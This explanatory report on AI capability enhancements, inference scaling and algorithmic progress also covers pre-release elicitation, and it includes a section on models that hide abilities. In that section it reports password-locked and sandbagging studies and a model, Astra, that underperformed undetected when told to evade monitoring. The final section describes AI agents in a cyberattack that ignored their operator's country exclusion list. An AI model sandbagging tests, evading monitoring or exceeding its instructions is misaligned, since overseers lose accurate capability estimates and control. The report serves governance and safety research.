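Davidson and colleagues concluded that many more people can improve an advanced model than can train one, because improving it costs much less. They cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. An enhancement that needs 1% of that compute would cost about $500,000, which a small company or a university could pay, and one that needs 0.01% would cost about $5,000. A new prompt needs no training, so anyone who can use the model can try one.

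Regulators could find a large training run by monitoring who uses many AI chips, but this would not reveal someone who spent $5,000 on further training. Davidson and colleagues therefore argue for rules on enhancements and the use of models as well as on training. Developers who offer a model through their own service can also watch for dangerous uses.

An enhancement can require little compute and still be difficult to develop, because somebody has to think of it, write the software and perhaps collect the data, as with the 800,000 labelled steps. Once a technique is public, however, others can copy it with much less work than it took to invent, which helps ordinary users as well as attackers.

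Most of the gains in the table come from a small model catching up with an existing larger model, which spreads a capability rather than creating a new one. Orca could learn from GPT-4 only because GPT-4 was better, so the same technique could not have improved the best model in the world. It could still give a capability to people who had no access to the larger model or who wanted to escape its owner's controls. The lower-bound method cannot measure how much an enhancement adds to the most capable model at the time, because there is no larger plain model to compare it with.

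*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, concludes from the 2023 research that enhancements will probably keep improving models gradually, but are unlikely to let a model skip several generations and match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. This is plausible for general ability but less convincing for a single skill, which may be all an attacker needs, because some of the lower bounds in the table already exceed a factor of ten.

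Villalobos later applied the research to law with Matteo Pistillo. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests that American regulators should count further training towards a compute threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Nearly every enhancement in the 2023 table would fall below that level. Pistillo and Villalobos also caution that current estimates of how much compute a technique saves come from experiments that were not designed to measure it. A law that converted each enhancement into a fixed number of FLOP would treat these estimates as more precise than they are.

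## Reasoning training and longer thinking since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. A chart reproduced in Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) shows that its score on a difficult mathematics test rose with both the compute used for this training and the compute used on each problem. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues had studied a year earlier took less than 1% of a model's original training compute. Reasoning training at first took about as little, but developers soon found that it was worth using far more.

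### Learning from answers that a program can check

The extra training is a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer gives a model a mathematics problem whose answer is 408. The model writes 16 attempts, and a program scores each one 1 if its last line is 408 and 0 if not. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. In a simplified version of GRPO, a common method, the training algorithm subtracts this average from each attempt's score, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

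The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Attempts in which it works in small steps, checks a result or starts again after a mistake tend to be right more often, so over many problems the model comes to write this way and its answers get longer. The method suits mathematics and programs that come with tests better than legal arguments, which have no answer key.

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that it mostly brings out behaviour the model learned in pre-training. Developers had earlier trained models on up to 14.3 million worked mathematics examples, yet reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems led to much higher scores. So few problems can hardly contain that much new mathematics. On this view, ordinary language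 models had a latent capability for long reasoning before anyone found the technique that brought it out.

The essay concedes that post-training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. Its argument best fits the first gains, which took little compute. Reinforcement learning on the scale that Reflection AI used for Beam could well add abilities that the model did not gain in pre-training.

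*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for such training into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights. A larger model uses more compute per token, so a fixed compute budget allows fewer attempts or updates. Attempts can be very long. If each one in the example runs to 10,000 tokens, the model writes 160,000 tokens to get 16 right-or-wrong scores, whereas pre-training corrects it at every token. This may be one reason Ord considers reinforcement learning extremely inefficient for the most advanced models.

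### Why GPT-5 took less training than GPT-4.5

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Less than a year later, xAI reportedly used about as much for reinforcement learning as for pre-training to develop Grok 4. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at roughly 10^26 FLOP and notes that the model does not seem to have improved much as a result. In experiments with much smaller models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of all training compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. If the share keeps rising with size, it will be larger still for commercial models, but they have thousands of times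 as many parameters as the models tested, so the trend may not hold.

This change interrupted a long trend at OpenAI. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the newsletter Transformer, each whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP but labels the estimate as imprecise.

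The researchers base their explanation on the finding that reasoning training gives the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In their illustration, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning training, a developer could cut the pre-training cost to $20 million and match GPT-4.5 for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million.

OpenAI could also have given GPT-4.5 the reasoning training and got an even better model, but Epoch AI suggests that it lacked the time. A large model takes longer to work through its practice tasks, developers have to design and collect those tasks, and each new technique needs many trial runs. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming. So OpenAI probably took a smaller model and trained it as far as its data and schedule allowed. This made the final training run cheaper,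 but OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development still grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, tripling post-training raises the total only from 101 to 103. Once post-training also takes 100 units, tripling it doubles the total from 200 to 400. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, so it would go from 1 unit to 100 in eight months. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

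That forecast appears to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described its training run as the company's largest, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At 10^15 operations a second each, 100,000 chips would exceed GPT-4.5's estimated training compute in about a week. The next run may be larger, since PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online.

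Epoch AI's reasoning is harder to check than its prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning but doesn't give the split. Outsiders also have fewer ways to estimate such figures than they used to. Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores, and for non-reasoning models these estimates are within a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models, whose scores may relate differently to training compute.

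### How much training a longer answer can replace

A customer can choose how hard GPT-6 Astra works on a request. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's results on an index that combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Effort setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Low | 43 |
| Medium | 52 |
| High | 55 |
| Extra high | 55 |
| Maximum | 57 |

The weights are the same in every row. Two thirds of the improvement comes from the first step up, and the step from high to extra high adds nothing. Developers pay for the improvement on every request. OpenAI charges them $50 per million output tokens through its API, so a 2,000-token answer costs 10 cents and a 200,000-token answer costs $10.

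The most general estimate of how inference compute can substitute for pre-training compute comes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). As Ord summarises it, using 10 times the inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, and the benefit often levels off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. If this relationship held for two tenfold increases, 100 times the inference compute would improve performance about as much as 9 to 100 times the pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform, on suitable tasks, like one trained with 9 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

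Other measurements are roughly consistent with this but narrower in scope. OpenAI tested a verifier on school word problems that used about 200 times the inference compute and gave a gain equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Caparelli Piochi reports in *The Inference Gap* that models that reason at length can outperform models 14 times larger at standard settings. This is possible on favourable tasks, but a typical task may gain much less.

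Ord expects the largest benefits on problems with checkable answers and those that take people a long time, such as hard mathematics. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion using a mathematical model of a system that writes several answers and picks the best. In this model, extra inference compute helps more than extra training if the system judges answers well and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

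The two views are compatible if "hard" means hard for the model. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, twenty independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 88% of the time, and a good checker can find it. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, twenty attempts will include a correct solution only 0.2% of the time. More inference compute therefore helps most with problems just beyond what a model can solve reliably, even if those problems would take a person days.

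A model half the size can write about twice as many answers with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) concludes that a developer who expects users to generate many answers should train a smaller model on more text than the usual rules recommend. If so, the best amount of training compute depends partly on how people will use the model.

Caparelli Piochi also cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, as a case of inference compute making up for less training compute. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. But o1 also reasons at length, so the comparison shows little about what a model gains from thinking longer. It is better evidence that DeepSeek had found a way to train a reasoning model with relatively little compute.

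### One improvement counted several times

People often add up three overlapping kinds of progress: enhancements to an existing model, *algorithmic progress* that reduces the compute needed to train the next model, and more compute at the time of use. Reasoning training can count as all three. It improved models that developers had already pre-trained, it let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and it helps only if the model then produces longer reasoning before answering.

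Suppose an old model took 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 50 on a test. A year later, the developer trains a new model with 10^24 FLOP, and it also scores 50 when it reasons at length. Reaching this score now takes a tenth of the training compute. When the new model has to answer at once, its score drops to what the old methods would have reached with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Better pre-training therefore accounts for a factor of 3, and reasoning training and longer thinking together account for the remaining factor of about 3.3. A forecaster who read of tenfold algorithmic progress in one study and a tenfold gain from reasoning in another might multiply them and get 100, although the total gain was 10.

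Comparisons between real models seldom isolate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at high effort, scores 2.65. Under the paper's central estimate of how much extra training compute raises a score, a developer would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to close that gap through added compute alone. The paper's other estimates imply anything from 16 to more than 100 times. This figure combines the effects of better data, better pre-training, reasoning training and longer thinking, which cannot be separated using the scores.

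Developers can also use inference compute to produce training data. OpenAI reportedly ran o1 many times to do this for its successor, o3, so o3 may need only a short answer where o1 needed a long one. Similarly, a large model can write the training examples for a small one. The small model then seems to have taken very little compute to train, unless one counts the compute that went into the large model. Epoch AI notes that there is no obvious right way to count it.

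### How fast training becomes cheaper

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A rate of 3× a year means a developer can get the same result with a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two.

Ho and colleagues estimate the rate from the equation

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

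where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* the quality of the methods and data. They found *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which Meta had trained in several sizes with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6. The answer depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20×, and with statistical error included the range runs from 1× to 50×. When they looked instead at the models with the best methods for their size, the rate was 9×.

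With *b* rising at this rate, models would improve by about 0.3 points a year even if training compute stopped growing. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, so algorithmic progress may account for roughly half of the improvement.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the available estimates and gave a best guess of 10× a year, including post-training. It also lists an estimate of 3× by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, published an estimate at the high end in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That paper tracks the model that reached each score on an index of test results with the least compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study. The last column of the table shows how long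 each rate would take to cut the compute needed for a result from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Months until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | – | 2–6× | 15–40 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, listed by Epoch AI | 3× | 2–40× | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9× | 3–40× | 13 |
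| Epoch AI, with post-training | 10× | 2–50× | 12 |
| MIRI | 60× | – | 7 |

The highest figure probably also reflects small models that learned from larger ones, as Orca did from GPT-4. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Learning from a larger model helps developers catch up faster, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a new best model. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that its method overestimates the rate, but that 3× was too low for developers who are catching up.

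Even a 10× yearly gain in efficiency is hard to explain by changes in model design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, which at that rate would mean a million-fold gain, yet their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training data.

Another explanation is that some improvements help larger models more. An earlier study had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for 3,360-fold, and 88% of that (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of training text. If they are right, companies with huge computing budgets have gained far more than small laboratories. But their experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to models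 trained with 100,000 times as much, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A rate of 3× to 10× a year seems the most reasonable working assumption for large developers, because several methods give results in that range. None of the estimates measures post-training well, since companies publish so little about it. A forecast that depends on the difference between 3× and 10× should be calculated with both values.

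### Who can use each kind of improvement

Algorithmic progress is useful only to people who train new models. Most people can't do that today, but more will be able to as costs fall. If the compute for a model like GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2023, the same performance three years later would cost about $1.9 million if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, or $50,000 if it improved 10× a year, before any fall in chip prices. A university could afford $1.9 million, and a determined individual could afford $50,000. These estimates are too low if the best methods work well only at large scale, and training also requires data and expertise.

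A paying customer can buy longer thinking immediately, and can add prompts and agent software. The developer still decides how long the model may think, and can refuse requests and watch for misuse. The capability a customer can get also depends on their budget, since OpenAI has charged ten times as much for access to the versions that use the most inference compute. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given test score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with about 3× due to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. The world's capacity to run AI agents also rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

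Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further and let it think for as long as they like, and no company can cap or monitor what they do. But they have to pay for the chips themselves. If a capability takes 100 times the usual inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord infers that stealing or downloading the weights would then be less attractive to someone who wants to run a model on a large scale, because most of the cost would remain. The cost of chips hardly matters to someone who needs answers to only a few questions about a chemical or biological weapon, and longer thinking increases the number of models that could answer them.

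The cost of long thinking can delay commercial adoption without delaying misuse. The first systems to match a skilled professional might cost more to run than the professional's salary, and few firms would use them until prices fell. An attacker who needed to succeed only once could pay the higher price as soon as the systems were available.

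## Testing for capability that has not yet appeared

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Passing a test shows that a model has the ability in question, but a model that fails may only have needed a better prompt, better tools or more inference compute than the testers gave it. An attacker who pays for longer thinking or writes better agent software may therefore get more out of a model than its developer did when testing it.

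*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. The gap that remains afterwards is

elicitation gap = attainable performance − tested performance

A model's attainable performance depends on who uses it and when. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking exercises in its developer's test. A skilled outside team could already reach 45% with its own agent software, and a technique discovered next year will raise this to 60%. The developer's test therefore understates attainable performance by 15 points today and by 30 points a year from now. The developer could measure the first 15 points by putting more effort into its test, but it can only forecast the other 15.

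### What an outside evaluator added to GPT-4

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured how much different kinds of work improved GPT-4's performance. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple website and answering difficult science questions using a browser. With the same basic agent software, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before post-training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did.

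METR then tried to raise the success rate by improving the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The rate rose to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. But a developer that tests only the raw model will miss most of what it can do.

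These results are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2024 they could have erred in either direction. METR could train GPT-4 further only through OpenAI's own service, and might have achieved larger gains with full access to the weights. But it had also left out some groups of tasks on which a similar agent never succeeded, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. The results also depended on the agent software. Two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a tester using either would have underestimated GPT-4.

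Six months after METR published its results, OpenAI announced o1. Its reasoning training, which METR had not tried, was the next large improvement. METR's eight points are therefore an estimate of what a competent team could add with the methods of early 2024, and are only weak evidence about what later methods could add.

There is little newer evidence about agent software. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* pointed out that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on a test of repairing real software with only a command line, compared with 74% for a more elaborate set-up. This is close to METR's result, but it covers only one model and one test. The post argues that evaluators either miss capabilities and give false reassurance, or find them and help everyone else to use them. Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by publishing a score without the technique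 behind it.

### Models trained to hide an ability

METR could not know how much ability its methods had missed. To check an elicitation method properly, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to hide what they could do. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote good programs when the prompt contained a password, but otherwise imitated the poor programs of a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

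The most effective method was *fine-tuning*, or further training on a small number of examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

Poor demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model became better than that model but often stayed well below its true level. This is a problem for testing the most advanced models, because there may be no person or other model good enough to demonstrate what they can do.

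Without good demonstrations, testers can let the model make many attempts and reward the successful ones. This recovered most of the locked model's programming ability but worked badly for mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it seldom reached a correct answer. As in reasoning training, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail.

Greenblatt and colleagues had added the lock to finished models, which might have made it easy to remove, so they also trained some very small models with the lock in place from the start. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also used locked models to compare elicitation methods.

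### A blind test by the UK's AI Security Institute

A model that deliberately underperforms on a test is *sandbagging*, and testers of a real model don't know whether it is doing this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied whether testers could detect it. Most of the researchers worked at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Two hid abilities in some tests, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which versions were sandbagging.

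| Phase | Time allowed | Methods | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 person-hours | Reading the model's answers, trying other prompts, measuring its internal activity | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 80 person-hours | Fine-tuning as well | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the testers missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three honest ones to be sandbagging. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average.

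They were much better at recovering the hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This matters less for a safety decision, because the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do, whatever the reason for the lower one.

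A demonstration helped only if it came from a task on which the model was hiding its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found that training on subjects the lock did not cover was not very effective. Testers therefore have to suspect a particular ability before they can bring it out.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might be harder to unlock than one trained to follow a simple rule. They studied only ten models, including those from a practice round, and used tests with clear right answers.

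Locked models also cover only one part of the elicitation gap, which is whether a tester can recover an ability that the model already has with the right prompt. They cannot show what new tools, better agent software or large-scale further training would add. Model M, from the example at the start, was not suppressing any ability in month 2, and fine-tuning might not have revealed what it could do with the agent software written later.

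### Current models that recognise a test

Commercial models can also sandbag, or deliberately do badly in tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI's researchers told it to evade monitoring. Astra also often mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, thought this made its results less useful. Apollo was mainly concerned about whether the model would behave as well outside a test, but a model that recognises a test also has the information it would need to sandbag.

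OpenAI stressed that its evidence of sandbagging came largely from tests in which researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring. That evidence shows that Astra can underperform undetected when told to, but not that it does so on its own.

### Forecasting gains that nobody has found yet

Even a perfect test on the day of release would miss later enhancements. Eli and Joel tried to forecast these for SaferAI, which works on assessing the risks of advanced models. They started from the compute-equivalent gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and added other techniques published up to October 2023.

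They first reduced each gain to fit an imagined average task. WebGPT's web browsing, for instance, helps mainly with factual questions, so they cut its gain from 20 to 8. Next they allowed for overlap between similar techniques by raising the smaller gain to a power below 1 before multiplying the gains. Looking up similar text had a gain of 2 and an exponent of 0.2, so it increased the total for tools from 8 to 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Toolformer, with a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, increased it to 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

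Finally, they combined the totals for the five kinds of enhancement, from the largest (C₁) to the smallest (C₅):

total gain = C₁ × C₂^0.6 × C₃^0.36 × C₄^0.216 × C₅^0.13

Each exponent is 0.6 times the previous one. By October 2023, the five totals were 169 for better data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for agent software and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total gain of about 45,000. The total gain grew roughly tenfold a year over the whole period.

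The value of 0.6 is a guess, as are the exponents for individual techniques. With 0.3 instead, the total grows about fourfold a year, and with 0.8 it grows about fortyfold. Eli and Joel ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously.

The total is hard to believe. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and 45,000 times as much would be 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, more than a hundred times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs have only recently passed. For the total to be right, an enhanced GPT-3 would have to match a plain model trained with that much compute on an average task. Eli and Joel also expect limits of this kind. For example, they think it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 until it programs as well as GPT-4.

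The estimate may be too high partly because it combines results from many different models. Someone who steals or downloads a model can only improve that one, and each new technique will probably add less than the last. But the estimate also leaves out techniques whose gains nobody could measure and any that used more than 10% of the original training compute, which would exclude reasoning training on the scale of Reflection AI's Beam. Eli and Joel recommend experiments that apply techniques from different years to the same model and track its raw scores on dangerous tasks. Their current forecast is too uncertain for developers to use it to judge how long a test result will stay valid.

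### How often developers promise to test again

Developers can also repeat their tests. Until October 2024, Anthropic's safety policy required a full assessment after three months of accumulated enhancements. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its staff to test often but less thoroughly. It also dropped a fixed safety margin and a rule about how much compute to spend on elicitation.

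Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still had the six-month rule. It also required a full assessment whenever a model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold. Effective compute includes better algorithms as well as more FLOP, so a fourfold increase means the model performs as well as if its developer had used four times the training compute with the old methods. Anthropic counted enhancements in calendar months because it had no good way to measure their effect. At Eli and Joel's central rate, six months of enhancements would increase effective compute by a factor of 3.2, close to the fourfold trigger, but their other assumptions give factors from 2 to 6.3.

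The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to assume when testing that attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, so it tested versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. It had to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning, agent software and expert prompts, and to estimate informally how much the results would improve before the next round of tests.

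Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed both triggers. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each Risk Report must include test results for every model it covers, but the policy does not specify when Anthropic has to repeat an old test with newer techniques.

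Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) bases the timing of reassessment on changes to the model instead of a fixed interval. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. After later post-training runs, it checks whether the model has become materially more capable, and repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine its earlier judgement that the risks were acceptable. It sets *alert thresholds* low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. It also tries to test with suitable agent software and inference compute, and may test more often if progress is fast.

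A check after each training run would not have caught M's improvement in month 8, because the programmer changed only the software around the model. Google DeepMind also monitors its models after release, so it might notice such a change by seeing how people use them. Under a calendar rule, an improvement can go undetected until the next scheduled test. If M's developer had scheduled tests for months 2 and 8, and the programmer had written the agent software in month 5, attackers could have used that software for three months before the second test.

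According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests models during development and before deployment. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that OpenAI combines frequent, lightweight tests with occasional deeper ones and treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. If a model appears to be sandbagging, OpenAI can look for a way to overcome it or use a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability.

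A developer can also base its precautions on what its tests can't rule out. On 7 August 2026, four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar rule. The company would treat a model as having reached a dangerous level unless it could show that the model was safely below it. This is a sensible way to use a lower bound, because a low score alone then can't justify weaker precautions.

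### What testers can know before release

For some risks, testers only need to get more out of a model than the likely attackers would, not find everything it could ever do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform all the lone terrorists likely to misuse the model. If the team can't get dangerous help from it, those terrorists probably can't either. The argument doesn't work for a government with more skilled staff than the testers.

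Such a team also can't outdo everyone who experiments with open models, but it can read what they publish and try their techniques as they appear. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model in response to the team's findings, so a test result only has to hold until the next test.

Once people have downloaded the weights, a negative test result has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Later tests can still warn hospitals and software companies about a new danger, but the developer can no longer restrict the model. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that users can probably remove safeguards easily by fine-tuning, so a model with released weights might never pass a test of how well its safeguards resist misuse. Safety then depends on the model lacking the dangerous ability, and failing to elicit that ability in a test does not prove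 that the model lacks it.

The best evidence before release that a model will not later prove capable of a dangerous task is that it still fails by a wide margin after testers have fine-tuned it on good demonstrations of the task and given it strong tools and plenty of inference compute. A narrow failure is much less reassuring, since one new technique could close the gap. A developer in doubt could first offer the model as a service and release the weights later, so that outsiders have time to discover what it can do while the developer can still withdraw it.

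## Which harms wait for adoption: building a risk timeline

To estimate when a model could cause a particular harm, a forecaster can add the two delays to the date on which its training ended:

date of harm = training date + enhancement delay + adoption delay for that harm

The *training date* is the day a developer finishes the initial training of a model that could do the harmful task with the right technique. The *enhancement delay* lasts until somebody finds that technique, and is zero if the model doesn't need one. The *adoption delay* lasts until the capability has enough users for the harm to occur. That may mean one criminal or half the companies in a country, so a forecaster has to estimate this delay separately for each harm.

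For the imagined model M, the break-in at the hospital came in month 0 + 8 + 2 = 10. The same model and technique led to safer software across the industry in month 0 + 8 + 52 = 60. Safer software is a benefit, but its date is calculated the same way.

The adoption delay also depends on who would cause the harm. A developer's own staff can use a capability as soon as it exists, but outsiders have to wait until the developer releases the model, somebody steals it, or a rival builds a similar one.

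If several models could cause the same harm, the timeline uses the earliest date on which any of them could do so. Suppose a model trained in January 2026 can do a task only with agent software that nobody writes until January 2028, while a better model trained in January 2027 can do it from the start. The capability then exists from January 2027. The older model's enhancement delay still matters for attackers who can download that model but can't get access to the newer one.

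The formula dates the first serious attempt, which may fail. Whether it succeeds depends on what the defenders have done by then.

### The average actor and the first one

Suppose 1,000 people or groups would misuse a new capability, and the time each takes to start using it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years. Those who haven't started yet then have the same chance of doing so each month. Half of the 1,000 will have started after 20 × ln 2 years, or about 14 years.

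The first one is much faster. The chance that a particular actor has not adopted after *t* years is e^(−*t*/20). If the actors are independent, the chance that none of the 1,000 has adopted is this number multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

(e^(−*t*/20))^1000 = e^(−50*t*)

The time until the first actor adopts is also exponentially distributed, with an average of one fiftieth of a year, or about a week. A harm that needed 100 of the 1,000 actors would take about two years, and only a harm that needed half of them would take the full 14 years.

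The one-week figure depends on assumptions that real attackers may not meet. The table changes one assumption at a time but keeps the average adoption time at 20 years.

| Assumption | Average time until the first actor adopts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent actors, equally likely to adopt in any month | 1 week |
| The chance of adopting starts at zero and rises steadily | 8 months |
| Every actor needs at least a year to prepare | 1 year and 1 week |
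| Only 10 actors want to cause the harm | 2 years |
| Every actor has to wait for the same ten-year obstacle to disappear | 10 years and 4 days |

In the last row, each actor's 20 years are made up of ten years held up by the shared obstacle and an average of ten years on its own part. Among 1,000 actors, a few will finish their own part very quickly, but none can get past the shared obstacle early. That obstacle might be the need for a material that only a handful of companies sell, or for a model that its developer keeps restricted.

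An obstacle delays the first adopter much less if even a few people can get round it. If just ten of the 1,000 can get round the ten-year obstacle, the first of those ten adopts after about a year. To date a harm of this kind, a forecaster therefore needs to know how many people would attempt it and which obstacles they share, and can learn very little about either from the average adoption time. Theft attracts far more people than mass murder does, which is one reason to expect AI-assisted cybercrime well before AI-assisted biological attacks.

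### Cyberattacks

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management server software used by schools and offices around the world. The attack began on 31 August 2026, four days after two flaws in the software became public. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote programs to exploit both flaws and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

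The operator used a cheap model with downloadable weights, not one of the leading American models. Nobody had to reorganise a company or ask a regulator for permission. The operator had imperfect control over the agents, which ignored a list of 28 countries they had been told to avoid.

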